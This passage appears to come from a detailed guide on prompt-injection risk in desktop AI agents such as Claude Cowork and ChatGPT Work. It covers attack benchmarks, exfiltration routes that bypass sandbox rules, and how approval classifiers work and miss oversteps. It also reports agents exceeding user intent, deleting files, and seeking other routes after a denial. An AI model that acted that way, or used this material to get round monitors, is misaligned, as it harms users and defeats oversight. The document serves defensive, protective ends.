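Even the 2.3% depends on treating the scenarios as a random sample of the attacks a user will meet, though Anthropic selected them. It chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack and used attacks written by professional testers, which probably makes the test harder than an average hostile page. It also says that the environments never appeared in training. But an attacker outside the company can try attacks that the 129 scenarios don't include. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive but doesn't say whether the testers could revise their attacks after auto mode blocked them. If they couldn't, the zero success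 rate shows that auto mode stops strong attacks that weren't designed to beat it.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who found the file-upload flaw behind the Cowork attack, then designed an attack for this target and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

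The firm's result of zero and Rehberger's success rate are compatible because the firm tested auto mode on 72 prepared scenarios, while Rehberger tested it on one he had built to get past it. His rate can't be an estimate for ordinary use, since he kept working until he had an attack that worked well enough to measure. But it does show that a zero over 72 scenarios doesn't mean an attacker would fail.

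### A public competition with 464 attackers

One way to avoid relying on attacks chosen by an agent's maker is to let outsiders write them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

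The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, which is closest to working through connectors. Another 15 involved coding and 8 involved screen control. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task. In one, a user had asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant controlled the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The participant's goal was to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

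The attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios a language model then graded the agent's final answer, and the attack failed if the answer gave the user a clue that something had gone wrong. Dziemian and colleagues added this rule because users tend to read the answer and skip the long log of actions.

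| Setting | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Tools such as email and shopping | 4.82% |
| Screen control | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Some attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. Participants still found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Gemini in all 37. Contrary to the general pattern, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often under screen control (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%). Successes accumulated steadily as participants made more attempts, so participants did not run out of weaknesses to exploit in any of the models.

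Because of the concealment rule, the headline rates understate how often the agents did harm. A user who notices a payment in the agent's summary has still lost the money, but the attack does not count as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on the final answer. Fewer than a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed it, which implies that Opus 4.5 acted on the attacker's instruction in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

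Other features of the design push the rates up. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. A stranger sending an email would have neither advantage. The organisers also asked for scanning layers to be switched off, and most models ran without extended thinking. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, and warn against treating them as a measure of a deployed product's security. Even for one-turn attacks, the bound holds only for these models and participants, since a better attack can always raise it.

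Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked in 44% to 81% of cases. None of the attacks they tried from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5, though all had succeeded against Qwen3 VL itself. An attacker who doesn't know which agent the victim uses would therefore do best to develop the attack on the most resistant model.

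One family of near-identical attack texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. The texts presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, much as LayerX used a puzzle to convince agents that they were playing a game. Attacks like these are a reason to distrust any test that consists only of crude orders to ignore the user.

### Old attacks on new models

Academic papers often report far higher rates than these. Published success rates for attacks against agents that use browsers and screens range from 42% to 98%. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, audited six papers on such attacks and tested whether the techniques still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were current at the time.

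He built eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and wrote 56 attack templates by hand. Some followed attacks described in the papers, such as a polite request, a fake workflow box or a button that seemed to belong to the task. He recorded 793 episodes, but 564 of them tested single-step tasks on two older models. The main result comes from longer tasks on the two newer models, where none of 140 attacks succeeded. He gives 2.6% as the upper limit of the 95% interval, calculated slightly more cautiously than the limit for the 129 scenarios above.

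The raw count was 2 successes in 158, both on a bank-balance task. Saban removed that task from the results because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. The reason is plausible, but the reported zero depends on removing the task.

Saban couldn't reproduce the published rates. For four of the six papers, nobody outside the research teams could, because the developers had retired the models tested and the researchers hadn't released the exact attack texts that their software had optimised. The WASP paper's headline figure of 58.3% counts cases in which the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions, but agents completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17% of cases, depending on the model.

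Saban attributes most of the gap to wording. In some of the papers, a program had rewritten the attack thousands of times and rewarded whatever worked, which produces odd text unlike anything in a model's safety training. Hand-written imitations read like the attacks that model makers already train against. This explanation is reasonable, but the newer models may also be harder to attack, and his experiment can't separate the two explanations because he changed the model and the text together. Saban cites Anthropic's report that the attack success rate in one browser test fell from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6.

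To test the wording explanation, he ran an automated attacker that appended random text to his templates and kept whatever did best. It failed in all 100 episodes. But it had only five tries for each combination of task and template, and the computing cost about $10 in total, so the result is weak evidence about attackers with large budgets, such as the program with up to 64 tries that Chen and colleagues used.

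The same two models did much worse when the hostile text arrived in a skill file, as it did in PromptArmor's attack on Cowork. In a coding test, Saban's best hand-written skill succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6, and the best one on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100. Across all the skills he tried, the average success rate was 33% on Sonnet 4.6 and 67% on GPT-5.4. He concludes that makers have protected their models better against hostile web pages than against hostile text from other channels.

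Attack success rates for web pages and skills aren't fully comparable. An agent has good reason to treat a web page as material to read, but a skill starts with more authority because it exists to be followed. Either way, a low success rate for browser attacks is no reason to be less careful with skills from strangers, even in the same product with the same model.

### From one encounter to a year

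A person's risk depends on both the success rate per attack and the number of attacks their agent encounters. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 has a 0.5% chance of success. If an agent encountered one hostile page a week, each with that chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 1 − 0.995⁵², or about 23%.

One page a week is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Evidence from the open web shows that planted text exists, but not how often an ordinary user's agent reads it. The result depends heavily on that frequency, as the table shows. The table's other two columns use Opus 5's single-attempt rate on the same benchmark (0.2%) and Opus 4.8's browser rate with auto mode (0.08%).

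| Hostile pages met (assumed) | At 0.5% each | At 0.2% each | At 0.08% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| One a week | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| One a day | 84% | 52% | 25% |

These calculations are for comparison and are not forecasts. They again assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. If attacks work reliably on some users' set-ups and never on others', the average risk is lower than the table suggests, but the risk for users with vulnerable set-ups is higher. The rates also come from strong attacks that had already worked in tests, while much of the hostile text on public pages is cruder.

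The table is more useful for comparing ways to reduce risk. Users can control how many hostile pages the agent reads, for instance by keeping it off open forums. Cutting that number to a quarter helps about as much as using a model with a quarter of the attack success rate.

### Which makers publish comparable figures

Anthropic reports rates by channel, with and without safeguards, and for both attempts and scenarios. It also publishes unflattering results. VentureBeat notes that the Opus 4.8 card reported a worse coding result than the previous model's, and that Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the live model for a week in addition to running its own tests. Anthropic was still preparing the equivalent exercise for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

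For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a single robustness score for one channel. The model scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 (higher is better). If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The gap between that 3.7% and the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 does not show that OpenAI's model is eight times safer, because OpenAI used known attacks and Anthropic used attackers who adapted. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 discussed prompt injection among its mitigations but gave no rate, and Meta published none either.

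A reader who compares makers by their own figures tends to penalise the one that tests hardest and publishes most. A shared test avoids this problem. The newer Gray Swan benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The organisers picked these attacks from a later round of the competition because the attacks had worked on several models. Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own and its rivals' models, and measured how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeded.

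| Model | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to developers, possibly with some. Any such safeguards would favour the rivals, so Claude's lead on these attacks is probably real. However, each of the 15 attempts is drawn from a fixed set of attacks, so the attacker can't adapt to the model. Anthropic proposed the original competition, and Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, which the laboratory can use to train against similar attacks. No outside body has repeated the comparison in these published results. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 and used bare models in standard environments,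 so it can't show whether Cowork or ChatGPT Work is the safer product in December 2026.

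## How to limit what the agent can reach

Users can limit the damage from a successful attack or an ordinary mistake, even though they can't make a given model harder to hijack, because an agent can leak only what it can read and damage only what it can change. Users set most of these limits before the task starts. It is sensible to start with the task itself, move on to folders, code, browser and connectors, and then look for ways around the limits.

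For example, a self-employed user might have 180 receipts from the past year, some as PDFs and some as photos. The user wants the agent to rename each file by date, shop and amount, add up the amounts for each month, and enter the twelve totals on a bookkeeping website.

### List what the task needs

The first step, before opening any settings, is to list what the agent must read, what it must change and where the result has to go. Here the agent must read and rename 180 files, and it needs access to one website, one account on that site and one form. It doesn't need the user's mail, other documents or control of the screen, and the code that renames the files doesn't need internet access.

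On the list of things the agent will read, the user can note who could have written each one. Shops wrote most of the receipts, and some arrived as attachments from senders the user never checked. The receipts are therefore untrusted, even if they have been in the user's own folder for months. The bookkeeping site mostly shows what the user typed into it. If the agent later asks for something that isn't on the list, the user has a reason to pause and check why.

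### Choose the folders

Connecting the whole Documents folder is quick and lets the agent find misfiled receipts. The agent renames the original files, so the user doesn't have to copy anything back. But it can also read the tax returns, contracts and passport scans, and could leak or overwrite them. A bigger folder also contains more files written by strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

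The alternative is a working folder that contains only copies of the receipts. Anthropic suggests using such a dedicated folder for Cowork. The user has to spend a few minutes filling it and put the renamed files back after checking them, and the agent can't look elsewhere for a missing receipt. Copies protect the originals from deletion, but a copied bank statement is as useful to a thief as the original, so what the user leaves out matters most. Shortcuts to the files don't give the same protection as copies, because a script can follow them back to the originals.

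Cowork's file tools can reach only the folders the user has connected. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, when a cloud task needs a local file, Claude fetches a copy of only that file, and deleting the session also deletes the copy. Claude can reach the folders only while the desktop app is open, so quitting the app cuts off access. Disconnecting folders left over from an old job before starting a new one keeps the file tools out of them.

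OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT Work's local mode to grant access only to the files the task needs. In the standard permission mode, ChatGPT can edit files in its workspace and asks before going beyond it. This may restrict editing more than reading. *Sandbox*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex, describes a default in which the agent can read files and edit within the workspace, and separate rules are needed to make particular files unreadable. It is safer to assume that the agent can read files outside the chosen folder in local mode.

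Uploading the receipts to a task on the web limits both products more firmly. ChatGPT Work can't directly access the computer's files from a web task, and a Cowork session started on the web can't use the connected folders. The user then has to download the renamed files and replace the old ones.

### Choose where the code runs

Cloud execution protects the user's computer from bad scripts, except for files in connected folders. The work also continues when the laptop is shut, which is convenient but means the user may not be watching.

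Local execution keeps more of the work on the user's computer, which may matter to someone who owes clients confidentiality. The protection is partial, because the model runs on the maker's servers and receives whatever the agent reads. Local isolation can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* mentions that in July researchers got Cowork to escape its local virtual machine and read credentials on a Mac.

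On October 6, 2026, Anthropic removed the option for Cowork users on personal plans to run new tasks only on their own computers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still describes both cloud and local sessions. Anthropic directs personal-plan users who want to run tasks locally to Claude Code in the desktop app, but several of the accidental deletions reported in 2025 and 2026 happened with Claude Code on people's own machines. Anyone who switches for privacy should be stricter about which folders the agent can access and about backing them up.

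ChatGPT Work can run in the cloud or on the desktop. According to Latent Space, the cloud version runs in an isolated virtual machine with its own managed Chrome. On the desktop, the limits depend on the permission mode. Renaming receipts never requires full access. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, warns that this mode lets ChatGPT edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, all without approval.

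### Why isolated code doesn't contain the agent

Cowork's isolation is strict where it applies. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that all traffic leaving a cloud sandbox goes through a proxy, which passes on only requests to permitted addresses. The proxy is outside the sandbox, so code inside can't reconfigure or bypass it.

But the agent does much of its work without that code. For example, once it has read a bank statement from a connected folder, the text is in the model's context and the next tool call can send it somewhere. If the agent runs a script to upload the text, the request reaches the proxy. If it emails the text through a connector, Anthropic's servers contact the mail service directly, and the request never enters the sandbox. If it types the text into a web form, the request leaves from the browser on the user's own computer.

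| Route out of a Cowork cloud session | Do egress rules apply? | What limits it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox | Yes | – |
| Web fetch | No | It opens only search results and addresses the user has shared |
| Connectors | No | Which connectors are on, and the permission for each tool |
| Claude in Chrome or the built-in browser | No | Site permissions and the accounts that are signed in |
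| Screen control | No | Which apps the user approves or blocks |

Anthropic says the exemption covers web fetch, web search, connectors and Claude in Chrome. It probably also applies to the built-in browser and screen control, because both act from the user's computer, outside the sandbox. The limit on web fetch makes it harder for an attacker to use planted text to get the agent to open an invented address containing stolen data, but a search query can still carry data.

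For the receipts, the best rule for outgoing traffic is no internet access. A short list of permitted addresses is weaker because an attacker may have an account at one of them, as PromptArmor showed with Anthropic's own file service. A limit on outgoing traffic can also have flaws unknown to its maker. The Hacker News (2026) reported one in ChatGPT, fixed in February 2026, that let a single malicious prompt leak messages and uploaded files.

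### Choose the browser and its accounts

A browser with no accounts signed in is safest, because a hostile page can't misuse an account that isn't open. An agent can compare printer prices without a login, but entering the totals requires one, so the user has to consider which other accounts are open in the same browser.

A user's everyday browser profile is usually signed in to most of their accounts, so an agent working in it can reach their mail, shopping and work accounts. This is convenient when the work is on a page the user already has open, such as a customer database. But screenshots also add anything visible in the agent's tab to the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government. A new profile has its own cookies and history, so it starts signed out everywhere.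 The user has to sign in again and remember which window belongs to which profile.

Cowork's built-in browser gives similar separation, provided the user is careful the first time it opens. It offers to import cookies from the user's own browser, and every site in the list is selected by default, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. The August launch post, Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, described banking, email and single sign-on sites as left out unless the user chose to include them. Someone who relies on that description could import a bank login by accepting the default list. For the receipts, it is safer to skip the import and sign in to the bookkeeping site by hand.

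Email logins need extra care because an attacker can use them to take over other accounts, as Zenity's researchers did. A login with a provider such as Google can also give access to many other sites. If the user signs in to a site in the built-in browser, Claude can still access that account in later Cowork sessions on the same computer, so it is safer to sign out when the job is done. A password manager offers only limited protection. With 1Password's integration, Claude can sign in without seeing the password, but it can still use the account afterwards.

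Cowork may also change browsers during a job. If the preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one, so a task meant for the nearly empty built-in browser could move to an everyday Chrome profile. If the user names a browser in the request, Claude asks before switching. People who already use Claude in Chrome should also check the setting, because the extension remains their default.

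ChatGPT's desktop app offers the same choice. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and tasks the user wants to keep inside the app, and the Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile. ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when an account is already open there. Accepting saves the user from logging in again but gives the agent access to everything else in that profile. The user can clear the built-in browser's cookies in the app's settings after a task.

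Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork uses the everyday browser. Microsoft says it works in a hidden Edge tab on sites where the user is already signed in, while the user follows its progress through chat updates and a side panel. Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet are built into the browser, so the main way to limit them is to control which accounts are signed in there. Gemini users can do this with a separate Chrome profile for agent tasks. People who normally use another browser can leave Comet signed out of everything the agent doesn't need.

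### Choose the connectors

A connector can give an agent less access than a signed-in browser does. A mail connector with only search and read tools can't send anything, while an agent in an open webmail tab can use every button on the page. But a connector often covers the whole account, including years of mail from strangers, so the user should turn on only the connectors on the task list, which for the receipts job means none.

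In Cowork, the user selects connectors from the "+" menu in the message box and can block individual tools, such as the one that sends mail. Anthropic's description of a related setting warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool. Anyone who restricts a tool that reads customer records should therefore check whether another connector can reach those records. ChatGPT has comparable settings for each app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists one that makes ChatGPT ask before it reads or changes anything and another that lets it read without asking. The second suits a calendar better than an inbox, because reading email exposes the agent to hostile text.

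The list of linked accounts can grow between jobs. Anthropic has begun a US beta that lets users on personal plans link bank, card, loan and investment accounts to Claude, and a connector check from last spring wouldn't include them.

### Look for ways around the limits

Each limit applies to one channel, and the agent may be able to reach the same thing through another. If a connector is off, for example, Claude may look for the same service in an open browser tab.

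1. Turn off screen control unless the task needs it. The connected folders don't limit it, and Cowork's usual prompt before a permanent deletion doesn't apply. Approving the computer's file manager in effect hands over every file the user can open. Anthropic provides a blocklist for apps the agent must never use.
2. In ChatGPT, open the computer-use settings and remove apps and websites that no longer need access. OpenAI keeps the permissions for its built-in browser on a separate settings page, so check both.
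3. Turn off memory for a sensitive task. Claude shares memory between chat and Cowork, so something it learns from a receipt could reappear in another conversation. The switch works only before the first message.
4. Remove plugins and desktop extensions that the task doesn't need, since some run their own server on the computer.
5. Close the Claude add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint. During a Cowork session, Claude can carry data from one program to the other without a specific request.
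6. Review scheduled tasks. Those that a personal user had set up on the computer moved to the cloud automatically in October, and a scheduled task can use connected folders whenever the desktop app is open.

Finally, users can test the limits by putting a text file containing a made-up sentence outside the working folder and asking the agent to read it. If it can, one of the settings doesn't do what the user thought. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the limits work, because an attacker might try a route the agent didn't.

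### What Lockdown Mode removes

ChatGPT has an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that closes many of the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes it as a restriction on outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls it deterministic, meaning that it applies fixed restrictions and doesn't depend on the model to recognise an attack.

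With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so search results may be out of date or missing. It can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode don't work, and code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, can't use the network. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features are unavailable. These are largely the features that make an agent useful, and OpenAI says the setting isn't for everyone.

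Lockdown Mode doesn't keep prompt injections out of what ChatGPT reads, so a hostile receipt that the user uploads can still make it give a wrong answer. The setting also doesn't change memory or affect Codex's network access. OpenAI lists agent mode as disabled in Lockdown Mode but doesn't mention ChatGPT Work, so the setting may not cover Work tasks. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, researchers at Check Point found that pop-up windows could get around Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI has since closed the gap.

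Willison (2026) infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's defaults don't provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. The inference is fair, because OpenAI would have little reason to remove so many features if the defaults already provided that protection. Lockdown Mode is most practical for work that doesn't need a live connection. With it on, ChatGPT could read the uploaded receipts and add them up, but it couldn't enter the totals on the website.

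### The receipts in one session or two

The simplest way to do the whole job is in one session. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* promotes this convenience with the example of a budget spreadsheet. Claude collects invoices from several vendor portals, then the user adds files from the computer in the same session. In the broad version of the receipts task, the user connects the Documents folder, uses their everyday Chrome profile, keeps a mail connector on and allows screen control.

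Suppose one receipt is a fake invoice with hidden text for AI assistants. In the broad session, the agent reads that text while it has access to the user's files and accounts.

The user can separate the two halves of the job instead:

1. In the first session, connect only the working folder of copies. Turn off connectors, screen control, memory and the code's internet access, and refuse any request to open a website. The agent renames the copies and lists the twelve totals.
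2. Check the totals. Disconnect the folder and start a new session, again without memory.
3. In the second session, use the built-in browser, signed in to the bookkeeping site only. Type the twelve numbers into the request and ask the agent to enter them.

| What the hidden text might attempt | One broad session | Two narrow sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Read tax returns or passport scans | Possible for anything in Documents | The first session has only receipts, the second has no files |
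| Send data to the attacker | By email, web form or upload | The first session could leak receipt details through a remaining route, such as a search query |
| Delete or overwrite files | Anything in Documents, and more through screen control | Only the copies |
| Act in the user's accounts | Any account open in Chrome, and the mail connector | None in the first session, and the second never reads the receipt |
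| Falsify a total | Possible | Possible, and the second session enters the wrong figure unless the user notices |

The first session reads text from strangers but can do little harm. The second can change a real account, but it receives only twelve numbers from the receipts. If it opened a spreadsheet from the first session instead, the hidden text could reach it through a column of notes. Passing only numbers works like the placeholders in data-flow control, except that the user enforces the rule by hand.

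The split doesn't catch a false total, but the user can check for one by adding up one or two months by hand, or by comparing each month with the bank statement without giving the agent the statement. In the second session, if strangers can post messages or upload invoices to the bookkeeping site, their text could still redirect the agent within that account.

Splitting the job takes perhaps 15 minutes, mostly to copy files and sign in. With only twelve numbers, it may be quicker to skip the second session and type them in by hand. That would also follow Anthropic's advice against using either browser for sensitive information such as financial accounts, since a bookkeeping site is similar. The second session is more worthwhile if the site requires all 180 receipts to be entered separately. In that case, it is better to pass on only the dates and amounts if the form allows it, because a shop's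 name is text that the sender of the receipt chose.

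## How to use approvals and supervision

An agent with narrow limits can still do harm. In the receipts job, it could overwrite the copies or enter a wrong total. While the task runs, the user can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, or stop the agent when something looks wrong.

### What a request for approval should show

Suppose an agent tidying a desktop asks for permission to clean up temporary files. Most people would approve. The table compares that request with one the user could judge.

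| | Vague request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Temporary files | /Users/maria/Pictures/Camera |
| Effect | Clean up | Delete 6,214 files |
| Can the user undo it? | Not stated | No, the files will bypass the bin |
| Where it came from | Not stated | The agent chose this folder, and the user never mentioned it |

The path must be resolved, meaning that software has replaced any variable such as `$HOME` with the actual folder and followed any links to the files' real location. Software, rather than the agent, should also count the files, because if the agent has wrongly identified a folder as empty, its description of the deletion will repeat the mistake.

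Because of prompt injection, it matters where the details of a request came from. A request to email an address the user typed can look just like a request to email one the agent just found on a web page. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. The paper also cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

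Many current prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the damage happened partly because prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

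For now, the user can refuse a vague approval request and ask for the full path, the number of files and a way to undo the change. It also helps to explain the refusal by naming the result to avoid, such as "Don't delete anything in Pictures", because agents usually look for another route after a denial and may just try a different command.

### What Cowork checks in each mode

Cowork has three approval modes, which determine which actions wait for the user's consent. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts. In "Automatically approve", or auto mode, an automatic check reviews most actions before they run and blocks those it judges unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", Claude generally doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic is making auto mode the default on personal and Team plans, so people who have never changed the setting may already be using it.

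For connectors, the outcome also depends on the permission set for each tool.

| Tool permission | Manually approve | Automatically approve | Skip all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs unchecked, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

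"Always allow" is easy to misjudge because, in auto mode, it exempts a tool from the automatic check as well as from the prompt. Destructive tools are an exception, but only if the connector labels them as destructive, and a tool that sends email may not be labeled that way. Someone who chose "Always allow" for sending mail to avoid prompts in manual mode may therefore have made it possible for their data to be stolen by email in auto mode without the automatic check.

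The "Always ask" setting, which Anthropic is still rolling out, is safer for tools that send, pay or share. Selecting "Always allow" in a later prompt, even on a phone, overrides it. The user's answer also replaces the automatic check, so the check can't catch an action the user approves carelessly.

Browser work has its own rules. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude must ask in every mode before it grants authorisations or enters potentially sensitive information, and that it may not make purchases or permanently delete emails. But the guide also says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in "Skip all approvals", so it would be unwise to rely on Claude asking first in that mode.

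Cowork also requires the user to select "Allow" before it permanently deletes files. Anthropic warns that this protection doesn't cover screen control. Under screen control, the user approves an app, and the agent can then click Delete in the computer's file manager without another prompt. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid deleting files this way, but says it may still do so. The user also may not get a warning before Claude overwrites a file, which can destroy just as much data.

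### When Codex and ChatGPT Work ask

ChatGPT's desktop app, which now includes Codex, has three permission levels. By default, the agent can read and edit files in its workspace, and it asks the user before using the internet or going beyond that workspace. Auto-review keeps the same limits but sends most of these requests to a second agent instead of the user. Full access removes the limits, so the agent no longer asks. Most of the Codex deletions that OpenAI investigated happened with full access on.

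OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing agent sees only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. A command that wipes files inside the workspace can run without review, so the user still needs a backup of that folder. When the agent controls the screen, its requests to use a new app go to the user even with auto-review on.

For TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, Barry Collins tried ChatGPT Work's default permissions in July 2026. ChatGPT asked permission before writing or editing files or opening apps, "to an almost irritating level". He still preferred this to full access, which he ruled out even for a computer with no personal data on it.

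When ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud, it may ask for access to a website, and the user signs in through a secure form, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* reports that the agent also asks for approval before actions such as submitting forms, making purchases and changing settings. These approvals are sensible, but they don't cover data leaked through a web address.

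With connected apps, OpenAI may require extra review for an action that affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. In Codex, an app's tool always needs approval if the app labels it destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. As in Cowork, this safeguard depends on the app's developer labeling the tool correctly.

### How action screening works

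Action screening automatically checks each proposed action before it runs, usually with a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works for its coding agent, though Cowork's version may differ in detail.

Suppose a user asks the agent to upload a report to a company drive. The upload fails, and the agent decides to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says auto mode blocked an action like this inside the company. The check works as follows:

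1. When a tool returns content, such as the drive's error message, a scanner looks for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to what the agent reads.
2. The agent proposes its next action. Fixed rules let it read files and edit those inside the project folder without further checks. Publishing a report goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action.
3. The software gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned.
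4. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point and run.
5. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier looks again and reasons at length. It considers what the action would really do, which rules apply and whether the user authorised it. The user asked for an upload to the company drive, so publication fails.
6. The agent receives the refusal and the reason, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it has to go back to the user.

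The classifier doesn't receive the web page or file, so text planted there can't influence it directly, and neither can the agent's arguments for its own plan. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a target the agent looked up from one it made up.

OpenAI's reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. This gives it more context, but it also means planted text can reach it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

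### Error rates over 1,000 actions

Anthropic published error rates for this process in March 2026. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from Anthropic employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data.

How many harmful actions get through depends on how many the agent attempts, which these tests don't measure. The table applies the rates to 1,000 actions under three assumptions.

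| Harmful actions among 1,000 (assumed) | Missed, if all are oversteps | Missed, if all are exfiltration | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 4 |

If one action in 1,000 is an overstep, the classifier would miss one overstep in about every 6,000 actions. Roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms, so users may start overruling them out of habit. With the quick decision alone, the classifier missed only 6.6% of oversteps, but it would have blocked about 85 harmless actions in every 1,000. The second look reduces false alarms enough to make the mode usable, but it also misses more oversteps.

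The 17% is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A vague request to clean something up makes this error more likely, whereas an instruction such as "Delete only the files I list, and nothing else" leaves less to interpret.

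Later tests gave different miss rates. In August, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with human testers. It missed 12% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test, but the test's 128 scenarios were deliberately ambiguous.

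Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial oversteps and 0.7% of artificial injection cases. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The two companies used different test cases, so their miss rates don't show which reviewer is better.

### Do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

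Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were asked to approve, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Human review added little to the automatic check because testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

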